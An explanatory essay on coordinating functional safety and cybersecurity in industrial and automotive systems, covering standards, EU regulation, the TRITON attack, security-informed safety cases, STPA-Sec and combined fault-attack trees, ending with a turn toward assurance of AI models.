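Since 2021, the car industry has had a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, alongside ISO 26262. Hänninen and colleagues complained that ISO 26262 did not mention security, which was true of its first edition. The second edition, published in December 2018, requires companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity staff.

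The main link between the two car standards is the severity of harm, which both disciplines rate in the same way, while each judges likelihood in its own way. Suppose the security team is studying how someone might interfere with a car's steering. They rate the possible injuries on the safety team's scale, from no injury to fatal. For likelihood, they rate how feasible the attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it would take, rather than using the safety team's estimate of how often a dangerous situation will arise.

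The two teams need this link because an attack can start in a part of the car that has little to do with safety. In 2015 researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and steering through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A safety team has little reason to study a radio unless the security team explains that an attacker could use it to reach the brakes. Regulation now covers security as well as safety. Under a United Nations regulation that the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity before it can sell them.

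Makers of industrial machines must follow a longer chain of references. IEC (2021) leaves specific security measures out of the current edition of IEC 62061 and refers readers to a companion document, IEC 63074. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the latest version of IEC 63074, identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for a machine's safety controls. The drawback of letting each committee write about what it knows is that an engineer designing a guard for a robot may need three sets of documents.

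### What European law adds

European law is making coordination compulsory for many manufacturers by including security requirements in a safety law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine's control system must also withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

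The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of the same machine. It covers most products with digital elements, though not cars, which have their own rules. Its reporting duty is already in force, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they will also have to supply security updates separately from feature updates. That should help safety engineers, who will have less new code to assess when they need only the security fix.

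The two laws overlap but stay separate. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the Act's requirements could help a manufacturer meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and on protection against corruption of software and data, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate this. The laws also start to apply at different times. A machine sold in February 2027 must withstand foreseeable attacks, but the supplier of its controller will not have to meet most of the Cyber Resilience Act for another ten months.

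### The TRITON attack

In 2017, two years before IEC published TR 63069, the TRITON malware reached safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. These were Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which do the same job as the shutdown computer in the reactor example. Stuxnet had already shown that malware could damage industrial equipment, but TRITON was the first publicly known attack on a safety system.

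A Triconex controller has three processors that check one another to catch hardware failures. StJohn-Green and Wetherill write that the intruders seem to have made a mistake that triggered this check. The controllers responded by shutting down part of the plant, first in June and again in August, without injuring anyone. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, later said that engineers had blamed the June shutdown on an equipment fault. Nobody discovered the intrusion until after the second shutdown.

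In 2018 the American security company FireEye linked the attack to a Russian government laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal, and that they later tried to break into the computers of an American company with similar refineries. No court has tried these allegations.

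The intruders reached the controllers through the plant's other networks, so the safety system was not in a protected environment. TR 63069 later based its approach on the assumption that safety systems are. A safety analysis that made this assumption would have given the controllers full credit for reducing risk while someone else could change their program.

Defenders of separate standards can reasonably reply that the plant did not follow the security guidance it already had. Schneider told its customers to isolate the safety network, lock the controller cabinets, and leave each controller's key in the programming position only while changing the program. Under IEC 62443, owners should also separate safety equipment from other control equipment. At Petro Rabigh, the key was in the programming position during the attack. Turning it out of that position would have blocked the malware, even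 though the intruders also used a flaw in the controller that Schneider had not known about. On this view, the plant needed better discipline, which a merged standard would not have provided.

This reply is convincing about the cause of the attack, but it also shows how much the safety analysis depended on a key that somebody could leave in the wrong position for months. Safety engineers assume that a valve will sometimes stick, so they test it every year. They could likewise list each security measure that their analysis relies on, test it regularly and set off an alarm when it lapses. Advocates of security-informed safety would go further and put such conditions in the safety case itself, but a company can carry out these checks with separate teams and standards.

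Schneider's guidance would not have helped with the June shutdown, when the engineers' only sign of an intruder was a safety system that had stopped the plant for no clear reason. TR 63069's chapter on handling security incidents is useful only after someone suspects that an incident is a security matter. A company that keeps the disciplines separate therefore needs a rule for when the safety team must call in the security team, and that rule should cover unexplained shutdowns.

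## Make security part of the safety case

Besides testing its security measures, a company can include them in the reactor's safety case, the structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. This approach is called security-informed safety. If someone then left a controller's key in the wrong position, a claim in the safety case would no longer hold, and the company would have to fix the problem or stop relying on the trip. IEC TR 63069 lets safety engineers assume that the countermeasures work, but security-informed safety requires evidence for that assumption.

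*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues for making security part of the safety case, under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". It says that safety systems now use the same commercial hardware, software and network protocols as other systems, and that their isolation from outside networks is often a myth, so engineers can no longer assume that a purpose-built or unconnected system is immune to malware. A safety case that covers only wear and honest mistakes therefore leaves out some of the ways the system could fail.

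The slogan is too strong if taken literally, since stealing a company's payroll data breaches its security without making its reactor more dangerous. In a later article with the same title, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) make the more defensible claim that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" unless it considers the impact of security. TRITON is good evidence for this weaker claim.

### The method, step by step

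The method starts from an existing safety case and has four steps:

1. Write the case out as claims, arguments and evidence, so that each claim about the system's behaviour is visible.
2. Ask how an attack could affect each claim. The hazards stay the same, because the vessel can still burst, but analysts may change their minds about how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident.
3. Look for security controls that could support the weakened claims. Bloomfield and colleagues take theirs from a catalogue by NIST, the American standards institute. For the claim that a device has the right settings, they list controls such as separating duties and restricting who can make changes.
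4. Work out how those controls affect the design, then go through the steps again. A login for changing the pressure limit, for example, adds software that may have faults of its own.

Analysts carry out a parallel risk assessment in eight steps. They describe the system and its surroundings, identify possible threats, adjust their models to suit those threats, and do a first analysis of consequences and weaknesses. They then work out specific attack scenarios, match them to attackers and rank the consequences by risk, review the defences and the remaining uncertainties, and report the results. When they study specific attacks, they concentrate on those with large consequences and on what differs from the existing analysis.

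### The trip's safety case, revised

Suppose the reactor has the two-channel trip and the relief valve gets no credit. The safety case must then show that the trip fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Most of the claims behind that figure need more support once the company considers attacks.

| Claim | Evidence if only accidents matter | What an attacker could do | Further evidence needed |
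|---|---|---|---|
| The trip acts at 15 bar | Design review and commissioning test | Raise the limit afterwards | Regular comparison of the installed program and limit with an approved copy |
| Both channels seldom fail together | An estimate that 5% of failures are shared | Change both limits with one stolen password | Tests showing that no single login, laptop or flaw gives access to both channels |
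| The delivered computers match the one that assessors examined | Model number and certificate | Alter the program before delivery | A valid digital signature and tests on the delivered computers |
| The yearly test finds failures | Signed test records | Falsify the records or infect the test laptop | A second person's check, using a separate pressure gauge |
| The trip will stay this dependable for 20 years | Maintenance plan | Use a flaw that someone discovers in year eight | A list of events that require a review of the case |

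The 5% estimate covers only accidents, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the two computers remain independent under attack. The company cannot make that claim while both computers accept limits from the same workstation.

The trip's risk reduction also depends heavily on how often staff compare the installed program with the approved copy. If an intruder disables both channels at a random time and leaves, and only the yearly test would reveal the damage, the trip will be out of action for six months on average. To keep its risk reduction of 2,000, the trip can be disabled for no more than about 1/3,800 of the time, so such attacks could succeed no more than once in 1,900 years. With a weekly comparison, the average outage falls to half a week, and the company could tolerate one successful attack every 37 years. Nobody can demonstrate that attacks will be that rare in either case,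 but one in 37 years is much easier to believe.

This calculation does not cover an attacker who disables the trip and the cooling together. Staff would also need to read the program through a connection that the attacker does not control, because a compromised computer could report the approved program while running another.

The company must also state which attackers the case covers. Bloomfield and colleagues want an explicit description of attackers and their resources, along with any assumptions about perimeter security. For the trip, the case might cover attackers up to security level 3. Because more capable attackers exist, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a claim about resilience, the ability to adapt and recover. At the reactor, evidence for that claim might include a drill in which staff stop the plant and restore the approved program from an offline copy.

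Even with all this evidence, companies in Britain would still have to show in the safety case that they had reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be hard for security risks. Companies must weigh the cost of another measure against the risk it removes, and nobody knows how much risk, for example, a second login removes.

### What the case studies found

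Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on the outline of a safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. They concluded that a significant part of the case would have to address security explicitly, and that the design would sometimes need substantial changes. Some claims, such as those about training and configuration, kept their wording but needed more detail. Other claims were new, such as one that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems.

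*Security-Informed Safety*, a third paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, covers smart devices in more depth. These are instruments, such as radiation monitors and relays, that contain a microprocessor and can be configured but not reprogrammed by users. The analysis draws on how British assessors examine such devices for nuclear plants.

It grades attackers on a five-level scale, from someone without access to the system up to an expert who can build a large test bed and influence expert insiders. The second-lowest level includes people who take part unknowingly, such as a technician with an infected laptop. An assessor who thinks only of hostile experts could easily miss that route.

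The study also found that confidentiality matters to safety even when the information has no commercial value. An attacker who knows a device's model can look up its flaws, and the search engine Shodan may reveal the model if the device is on the internet. To protect the supply chain, the study suggests buying devices anonymously or at random, so that a supplier doesn't know which ones are going to a nuclear plant. Assessors could also examine the delivered devices instead of a typical example.

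Evidence is less trustworthy when attacks are possible. IEC 61508 already requires engineers to allow for errors made by their software tools. To account for attacks, they must also ask whether someone has altered the compiler to insert malicious code, or the test program to hide what it finds. The study recommends that the safety case explicitly claim that its evidence is trustworthy, perhaps with a separate claim for each organisation that supplies evidence.

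Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues also consider what to do when safety and security rules conflict during operation. If the threat is high and the plant is running normally, security rules can take priority, as long as the safety analysis shows the extra restrictions are acceptable. If the plant is in trouble and the threat is low, staff can relax the security rules, as long as other measures cover the threats in the meantime. If the threat is high and the plant also has a serious safety problem, they call the situation very uncertain and suggest that staff may need a way to override the security rules manually.

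The same scrutiny can also expose exaggerated claims of danger. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, used a flight simulator to demonstrate what he said was a way to hijack aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper security-informed case would have shown that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems.

These studies show convincingly which parts of a safety case need to change. They do not compare plants that revised their cases with plants that did not, so they provide no evidence that the method prevents attacks. Netkachova and Bloomfield also say that companies do not want to "pay twice for assurance", but they give no figures for what a combined case would save.

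Official bodies have adopted the idea anyway. *Security-informed safety*, from NPSA, the British authority for protective security, repeats the slogan and recommends the claims, arguments and evidence method. NPSA also has a code of practice for railways, with recommendations on everything from company culture to incident handling. Guidance from ISO (2025) covers assurance cases for the safety and security of health software.

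### The 2025 guidance on co-assurance

In March 2025 the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit network of safety specialists, published *Security Informed Safety*, which gives guidance on through-life co-assurance, meaning linked work on a system's safety and security from concept to disposal. It extends a code of practice from the IET, a professional body for engineers. SCSC thought engineers had plenty of principles but little advice on how to organise an argument covering both safety and security.

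The guidance builds this argument with the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). Johnson and Kelly designed SSAF as a compromise between keeping safety and security work separate and merging them fully (*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, 2019). They doubted that a single merged process would work, because security teams are often too small to attend every meeting and joint brainstorming assumes that everyone is competent to contribute.

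SSAF therefore keeps two teams and two arguments but gives both arguments the same structure. Johnson and Kelly took principles that earlier researchers had drawn from software safety standards and rewrote them for security. At the trip, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Security requirements address the ways in which software could make the system vulnerable, such as by accepting a new pressure limit from anyone.
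2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down. "Only authorised engineers may change the limit" must not turn into "the workstation has a password".
3. The finished software meets the requirements.
4. Developers find and deal with vulnerabilities that the software itself introduces, such as a flaw in the login page.
5. The evidence is as strong as the software's contribution to the risk demands.

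The shared structure makes it easier to see where one team's claim depends on the other's. The safety team's claim that the limit is 15 bar depends on the security team's claim that only certain engineers can change it. If one of those engineers' passwords leaks, the security team knows which safety claim is in doubt. The teams exchange this information at agreed synchronisation points. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) applies the framework to IEC 61508 and Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It uses a Bayesian belief network, which represents how the probability of one statement depends on others.

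Synchronisation should reveal disagreements before design changes become expensive, but it does not settle them. Suppose the security team wants to patch the shutdown computer now, and the safety team wants to wait for the annual shutdown. The two arguments show which claims each choice would weaken, but not which loss is worse. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist from one discipline would have the knowledge or authority to decide alone, and warn that the specialist may be overconfident about the other field. The company therefore needs to name someone who can decide after hearing from both teams.

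SCSC is still working on this problem. After the guidance came out, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* listed trade-offs between safety and security risks among the subjects it was considering for its next document. The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025) said there had been no model tools or practices for integrating safety and human factors work with Secure by Design, a policy of considering security from the start of a project.

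### Claims that expire

The most serious objection is that a security claim can become invalid while the equipment still works. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues give the example of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file. A controller can use the fingerprint to check that a new program is the approved one. SHA-1, a widely used hash function, dates from 1995. In 2017, when many safety controllers from 2000 would still have been in service, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An attacker who could make such a pair might get one file approved and then install the other.

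Patches can also make a safety case out of date before it is finished. Johnson and Kelly note that several major patches may come out before a joint analysis is complete.

Supporters can reply that the plant's safety depends on these claims whether or not anyone writes them down. A written claim with a review date at least lets an inspector see that it has lapsed. Engineers can also limit the rework by making the parts that security depends on easy to replace, such as by putting the fingerprint check in the reactor's network guard instead of in the trip. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues suggest using a mixture of devices and maintaining them in stages, so that one flaw does not affect them all. They still accept that safety approval may be too slow for security work, partly because of how institutions operate, which better notation will not fix.

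### Arguments that attackers can read

Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument gives attackers a "clear blueprint" of a system's weaknesses. The revised case for the trip, for example, would list the routes to the pressure limit and the checks on each one. Johnson and Kelly add that systems often go unattacked because attackers lack the motive rather than the means.

To avoid helping attackers, a company should publish only the main claims of its safety case and show the details to regulators and assessors. The smart-device study treats parts of the assessment as confidential for this reason. But restricting the details leaves fewer people to find mistakes, and safety engineers rely on open criticism. Secrecy also gives little protection against a former employee who helped to write the case, so the company should not count it as one of the trip's main defences.

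### Losses that injure no one

Making security part of a safety case can also lead a company to neglect attacks that injure nobody. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the issues in a combined case into those that concern only safety, only security, or both. Encrypting the production records for ransom and stealing the recipe for the reaction are security-only issues. Johnson and Kelly say that safety often takes precedence in critical systems, and that this contributes to an oversimplified view of security.

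Bloomfield and colleagues partly answer this objection by adding claims about protecting valuable information, including recipes. But a safety inspector has little reason to care about trade secrets, and including them makes the safety case longer and harder to review. Claims about them seem to fit better in a separate security case, linked to the safety case wherever the two overlap. SSAF allows this because it has separate arguments for safety and security.

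Security teams would then have to adopt a method from safety engineering. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) discuss the challenges of that transfer. They write that producing a security case "appears" compatible with typical evaluation processes, and they expect it to help with training and corporate memory. For example, if the engineer who chose the key switch retires, a successor could read which attacks it was meant to stop before deciding whether to remove it.

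## Analyse accidents and attacks together

Even when the two arguments are linked, two teams still search for causes separately. Some researchers propose analysing the reactor once instead, looking for every way it could be harmed, whether by worn parts, design mistakes or intruders. Their methods mainly either examine how people and computers control the system or combine fault trees with attack trees.

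### STPA and its security extension

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because she thought older methods focused too much on broken parts. Fault trees suited the fairly simple machines of the 1970s, whose designers could find most of their mistakes before use. Software can cause an accident while working exactly as programmed, as when a shutdown computer waits for the pressure to reach 25 bar. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. Analysts decide what the system must never do, then look for ways its controllers could let that happen.

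Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to attacks. Their version, STPA-Sec, shifts attention from the threat to the system structure that left an opening for it. At the reactor, the analysis would have five steps:

1. List the unacceptable losses, such as a death, the destruction of the vessel or a long halt in production.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to those losses and turn each one into a constraint. From the hazard of overpressure comes the constraint that the feed valve must close whenever the pressure reaches 15 bar.
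3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. Managers set rules for engineers, engineers set the pressure limit, the computer commands the valve, and the sensor reports the pressure.
4. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
5. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Safety and security analysts do the first four steps in the same way. In the last step, STPA-Sec adds deliberate actions to the possible causes.

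In the fourth step, analysts check each command against four kinds of unsafe control action. For the command to close the feed valve, they might write:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| The command does not come when needed | The pressure reaches 15 bar and the valve stays open |
| The command comes when it does harm | The valve closes during normal running and production stops |
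| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The valve closes after the pressure has passed what the vessel can bear |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve reopens when the pressure dips, while the reaction is still overheating |

Analysts must also consider a correct command that has no effect, for instance because the valve has stuck.

In the fifth step they might ask why the computer would send no command at 15 bar. Any controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and the computer's model consists of a pressure reading and a limit. The reading could be wrong because residue has clogged the pipe, a noise filter has delayed the signal, or an intruder is replaying an hour of normal readings. The limit could be wrong because a designer made a mistake or an intruder changed it. The same questions apply to people. An engineer might raise the limit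 after a series of false shutdowns, without knowing that an extortionist had caused them.

Because every scenario leads back to one of a few losses, reviewers can spot gaps in the set of scenarios more easily than in a long list of threats. They still cannot prove that the set is complete.

### Why Leveson puts intent last

Leveson considers intent unimportant for most of the analysis, because a chemical explosion does the same harm whether or not it was deliberate. Her example is Stuxnet's sabotage of Iran's centrifuges. The constraint was that the centrifuges must never spin faster than a certain speed. A mechanical limiter would have kept them from exceeding it, whether the cause was a software mistake, a confused operator or malware.

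She and Young also argue that designers know their system far better than they know its attackers. A system probably has fewer weaknesses than threats, and removing one weakness can stop several threats, including some nobody has thought of. A company that starts with a list of attackers may prepare for the wrong ones. Strong defences against a sophisticated attacker may still leave a careless procedure that an unskilled attacker can exploit.

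The argument works well for the pressure limit. A mechanical pressure switch would close the valve at 15 bar whether a designer had mistyped the limit in the computer or an intruder had changed it.

But accidents and attacks can require different ways of enforcing the same constraint. Suppose the computer must ignore any pressure reading that has changed on its way from the sensor. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, will reveal most changes caused by electrical noise. An intruder, though, can change the reading and calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting this takes a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) points out that such a code also catches accidental corruption, which makes the checksum unnecessary.

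An engineer who never asked about intent might reasonably have chosen the simpler checksum. Young and Leveson do consider attackers, in the last step of their method. They argue persuasively that a team can set its constraints without knowing who might attack, but the team needs to know this before it chooses its protections.

### Gaps in STPA-Sec and attempts to fill them

The last step is also where users of STPA-Sec have had the most trouble. In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) tried the method on the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber‐physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports their two main criticisms. The guidance on finding deliberate causes was hard to apply, and the diagram of the control loop lacked security elements,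 so analysts had difficulty seeing the system as an attacker would.

Schmittner and colleagues responded by defining a shared vocabulary and adding prompts to the control loop, including tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. For the trip, the last prompt would lead analysts to ask what happens if someone floods the network so that pressure readings arrive late. The improved method still works only from the top down, whereas the car standard ISO 26262 recommends working from the bottom up as well.

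STPA-SafeSec, from 2017, adds a second diagram that links each part of the control structure to real components. The control structure might show a single arrow from the engineers to the pressure limit, but an intruder attacks the equipment behind that arrow, such as the workstation and a network switch. A further extension, published in 2023, uses a logic algorithm to find requirements that cannot all hold, such as "anyone may stop the reactor" and "every command requires a login". Sun and colleagues note that its developers evaluated it on only one case, a simulated chemical plant.

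STPA-Sec can also miss attacks that do not affect control. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) found this in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, when they analysed the Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. Encryption was easy to overlook because it seemed irrelevant to how the boat steered. They tried adding five established security methods to STPA-Sec and counted the extra threats each one revealed.

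| Method added to STPA-Sec | Extra threats found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Diagram of the people and services involved | 0 |

The data flow diagram was also the easiest to draw, because each part of the control structure corresponded to one part of the diagram. Most of the five threats it revealed involved missing encryption, so they are closer to one finding repeated in several places than to five separate findings.

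Torkildson and colleagues then did the security analysis before the safety analysis and found more communication links that needed protection. They recommend analysing security both before and after safety. This advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They had already analysed the same boat in the usual order, so they may have found more the second time partly because they knew the boat better.

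### A tree with both faults and attacks

Engineers can combine fault trees and attack trees fairly easily, because both use AND where several events must happen together and OR where any one is enough. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to attach an attack tree to an event at the bottom of a fault tree, such as "the door lock fails", to show how someone could cause it.

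Suppose the company replaces the trip's second computer with a mechanical pressure switch that has its own valve. A small tree for the new design would show that the vessel bursts only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The cooling fails.
- Channel 1, the computer, does not close its valve. Either a part has failed, or an intruder has raised the limit, which takes both a stolen password and a key left in the programming position.
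- Channel 2, the mechanical switch, does not close its valve because a part has failed.

A cut set is a combination of events that leads to the accident at the top of the tree. It is minimal if removing any event from it would prevent the accident. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

1. The cooling fails, a part fails in channel 1, and a part fails in channel 2.
2. The cooling fails, an intruder steals a password, somebody leaves the key in the wrong position, and a part fails in channel 2.

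(A cause that disables both channels, such as residue in a shared pipe, would add another.)

The second set needs both an attack and ordinary failures, so separate analyses would probably miss it. The safety team's fault tree contains no intruder, so the team would rely on the computer and see that a key in the wrong position does nothing by itself. The security team would see that an intruder can disable the computer but cannot reach the switch. It might conclude that no attack can burst the vessel, even though the safety team knows the switch can fail.

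The combined tree also shows how much the mechanical switch is worth. Suppose it fails as often as the computer channel did and 5% of failures still affect both channels, so that without attacks the trip's failure probability remains 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. If an intruder has disabled channel 1, only the switch is left, and its average failure probability with yearly tests is 4.4 × 10⁻³. With q as the chance that channel 1 is disabled when the cooling fails, the overall probability is:

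(1 − q) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ + q × 4.4 × 10⁻³

Without credit for the relief valve, the reactor needs a figure no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁴, so q can be as high as about 6%. It had to stay below one in 3,800 when one attack could disable both channels. If only the yearly test would reveal the tampering, the company could now tolerate a successful attack about every eight years, where before it could tolerate only one every 1,900 years.

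The cheapest improvement may be an ordinary maintenance measure. Testing the switch monthly would reduce its average failure probability to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The trip would then meet its target even if an intruder had permanently disabled the computer. A security team working alone would be more likely to ask for another login, and a safety team working alone would see little reason to test a reliable switch so often. (Monthly tests have costs of their own, including interruptions to production and more chances for a technician to leave something disconnected.)

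These figures assume that the attack and the failure of the switch are independent. Kolb and colleagues note that fault trees and attack trees generally assume this of the events at the bottom. But an intruder who can read the maintenance records might wait until the switch is out of order. An intruder who can also stop the cooling would not need to wait for an accident. Even without knowing whether the switch worked, they would burst the vessel in about one attempt in 230.

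### What the trees can calculate

Safety and security analysts calculate OR gates differently, which causes a problem when their trees are combined. Suppose there are two ways to defeat a channel, with probabilities of 30% and 40%. If they are independent failures, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12, or 58%. In an attack tree, analysts usually take the larger figure, 40%, assuming the attacker picks the best route. If the attacker can try both routes, 58% may be correct. Analysts building a combined tree therefore have to decide which rule applies at each OR gate.

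Besides AND and OR, attack-fault trees, introduced in 2017, can represent events that trigger others and events that must happen in a particular order, such as an intruder getting into the workstation before changing the limit. Analysts give each attack step values for time, cost and required skill, then convert the tree into a model that software can simulate many times. The results might show how likely an intruder is to change the limit within 30 days on a budget of $50,000, or how much that chance would rise if the budget doubled.

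Another version, Boolean logic driven Markov processes, describes how each part of a system moves between states such as "working" and "failed". It can estimate the average time before an attack succeeds and list the sequences of steps most likely to succeed. A further version, the attack tree bow-tie, puts the causes of an accident on one side of a diagram and its possible consequences on the other, and rates each combination of causes separately for safety and security.

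The weak point is the numbers for the attacks. Analysts usually have to estimate an attacker's skill, budget and chance of success, and more sophisticated simulation does not help if its main inputs are guesses. Nigam and colleagues say that detailed quantitative evaluations "no longer make sense" once attacks are included, because attacks and faults have probabilities of different orders of magnitude. They list finding a replacement among the field's open problems.

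The trees are more useful for finding how good a guess needs to be. The company cannot measure q, but it can judge more confidently whether q is below 6% than whether it is below one in 3,800. CLOPA, a method from 2022, uses equations in a similar way. It sets an upper limit on the probability of physical failure, given the probability that security fails, so designers can see which combinations of safety and security are acceptable. Sun and colleagues point out that CLOPA ignores attacks that only leak information.

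Even as a qualitative model, a plain tree handles conflicts between safety and security badly, because the same event can cause one harm and prevent another. Kolb and colleagues tried to model a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire, in each of the 14 methods they studied. Some methods can represent the conflict with a NOT gate or by modelling the door's possible states, but none introduced anything specifically for such conflicts or a new measure for weighing safety against security.

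### Extending the safety worksheets

Companies that find these methods too demanding can add attacks to the worksheets they already use. One common worksheet comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system function by function and record how each could fail, why, and with what effect. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, normally from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to rank the failures. FMVEA, published in 2014, adds vulnerabilities (the V) to the same analysis. A row for "the pressure reading is wrong because the sensor has drifted" might sit beside one for "the pressure reading is wrong because an intruder forged it". Engineers estimate the likelihood of the forgery from the attacker's motivation and ability and from how exposed the system is. The method fits easily into existing practice and works best once the design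 is fairly detailed. But each row deals with only one cause, so a team could fill in the whole worksheet without noticing the combination of an intruder, a misplaced key and a failed switch.

SAHARA, published in 2015, does something similar for the hazard analysis that car makers carry out under ISO 26262. Analysts first look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack, including forging an identity, altering data and blocking a service. They rate each threat by the equipment and knowledge it requires and the harm it could do. A threat that could endanger life goes to the safety team, which treats it as a possible cause of a hazard. For example, a thief unlocking a parked car would remain a security matter, while a false message that applies the brakes on a motorway would also enter the safety analysis. The rule is clear, but it depends on the security team recognising the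 danger, which may be difficult if a threat becomes life-threatening only when something else has failed.

### How well do joint methods work?

Researchers have produced many joint methods but comparatively little evidence that they work. In their 2020 survey, Kavallieratos and colleagues reviewed 68 methods spanning about 20 years. They classed 37 as integrated, meaning that safety and security have separate but linked processes, and 31 as unified, with a single process for both.

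| Finding | Number of the 68 methods |
|---|---|
| Fully quantitative | 2 |
| Draw on safety or security standards | 20 |
| No software tool | 41 |
| Do not deal with conflicts between safety and security | 49 |

The lack of tools surprised Kavallieratos and colleagues, since the methods are meant for real, complicated systems. They also found that few papers reported any validation of their proposed methods.

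Kavallieratos and colleagues found that unified methods tend to produce fewer conflicting results, while integrated methods tend to examine each discipline more thoroughly. The conflicts between patching and testing at the reactor exist whether or not an analysis reports them, so a method that finds none may have looked less closely. They also cite the concern that unified analyses reduce developers' understanding of the system and leave some risks unnoticed.

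A wider search had similar results. Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020), in *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, selected 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found no dominant method. Mathematical methods for proving properties of a design appeared in 23 of them, and STPA or related methods appeared in seven. Only four publications covered every stage of development, and three of those included no evaluation in any industry. Only three of the 95 focused on testing.

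The more recent survey by Sun and colleagues judges 19 methods for industrial systems by 12 criteria, including whether a method uses diagrams, whether it can follow changes over time and whether it supports the whole life cycle. These are reasonable criteria for a buyer, but none of the 12 covers whether a method finds the right problems. Sun and colleagues say it is hard to judge whether one method from 2020 would work in practice, because it has not been thoroughly evaluated. Another method relies on a database of known risks and so cannot discover new ones.

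The most favourable claims are about STPA. Leveson says that researchers and companies have compared the system-theoretic approach with traditional ones about a hundred times, and that it did better every time. She also says that companies use it in almost every industry, particularly aviation and car making. Such comparisons typically count the scenarios found with each method, and STPA plausibly finds more because it looks for design mistakes and misunderstandings that a fault tree of broken parts would leave out. But finding more scenarios does not necessarily make a plant safer, especially if engineers lack the time to deal with them all. The result may also depend on which method STPA is compared with. Sun and colleagues mention a comparison with UFoI-E, a newer joint method that traces uncontrolled flows of energy and information, in which the two methods found about as much with similar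 effort.

A better test would give several teams of similar experience the same plant design, containing deliberate flaws. Some teams would analyse safety and security separately and exchange results, while others would use a joint method for the same number of hours. At least a few of the flaws should need both an attack and an ordinary failure to cause harm, since joint methods ought to have the greatest advantage there. The organisers could then count how many of the flaws each team found and how many harmless features it reported as dangerous.

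The company does not have to wait for such a test before using parts of the joint approach on the reactor. It could use STPA early, while the design is still easy to change, and later build a small combined tree for the few accidents that could kill someone. It would still need the reliability calculation for the valve and the threat model for the computer. The tree would take perhaps a few days' work, and its second cut set alone would justify testing the mechanical switch more often.

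## The case for borrowing from safety engineering

All the methods so far start from a known plant with a known purpose, which developers of general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, don't have. Such a model learns from a huge amount of text or images, and people then use it for anything from homework to writing software. The most capable models are known as frontier AI. Some safety engineers argue that AI assurance should still borrow mainly from their discipline, because the main concern is the harm a system does to people.

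Suppose the chemical company lets a large language model run the reactor's ordinary controls, adjusting the feed and the cooling, and leaves the trip unchanged. The model then makes a wrong adjustment and the pressure climbs. Nobody has attacked the plant, so engineers could not have predicted this failure from a list of possible attackers.

### Harm without an attacker

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a model does to people, while threat modelling concerns how outsiders could compromise the model. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wrote the paper in March 2023 and released it again in June 2026. Its examples are old models such as GPT-3, but the argument does not depend on them.

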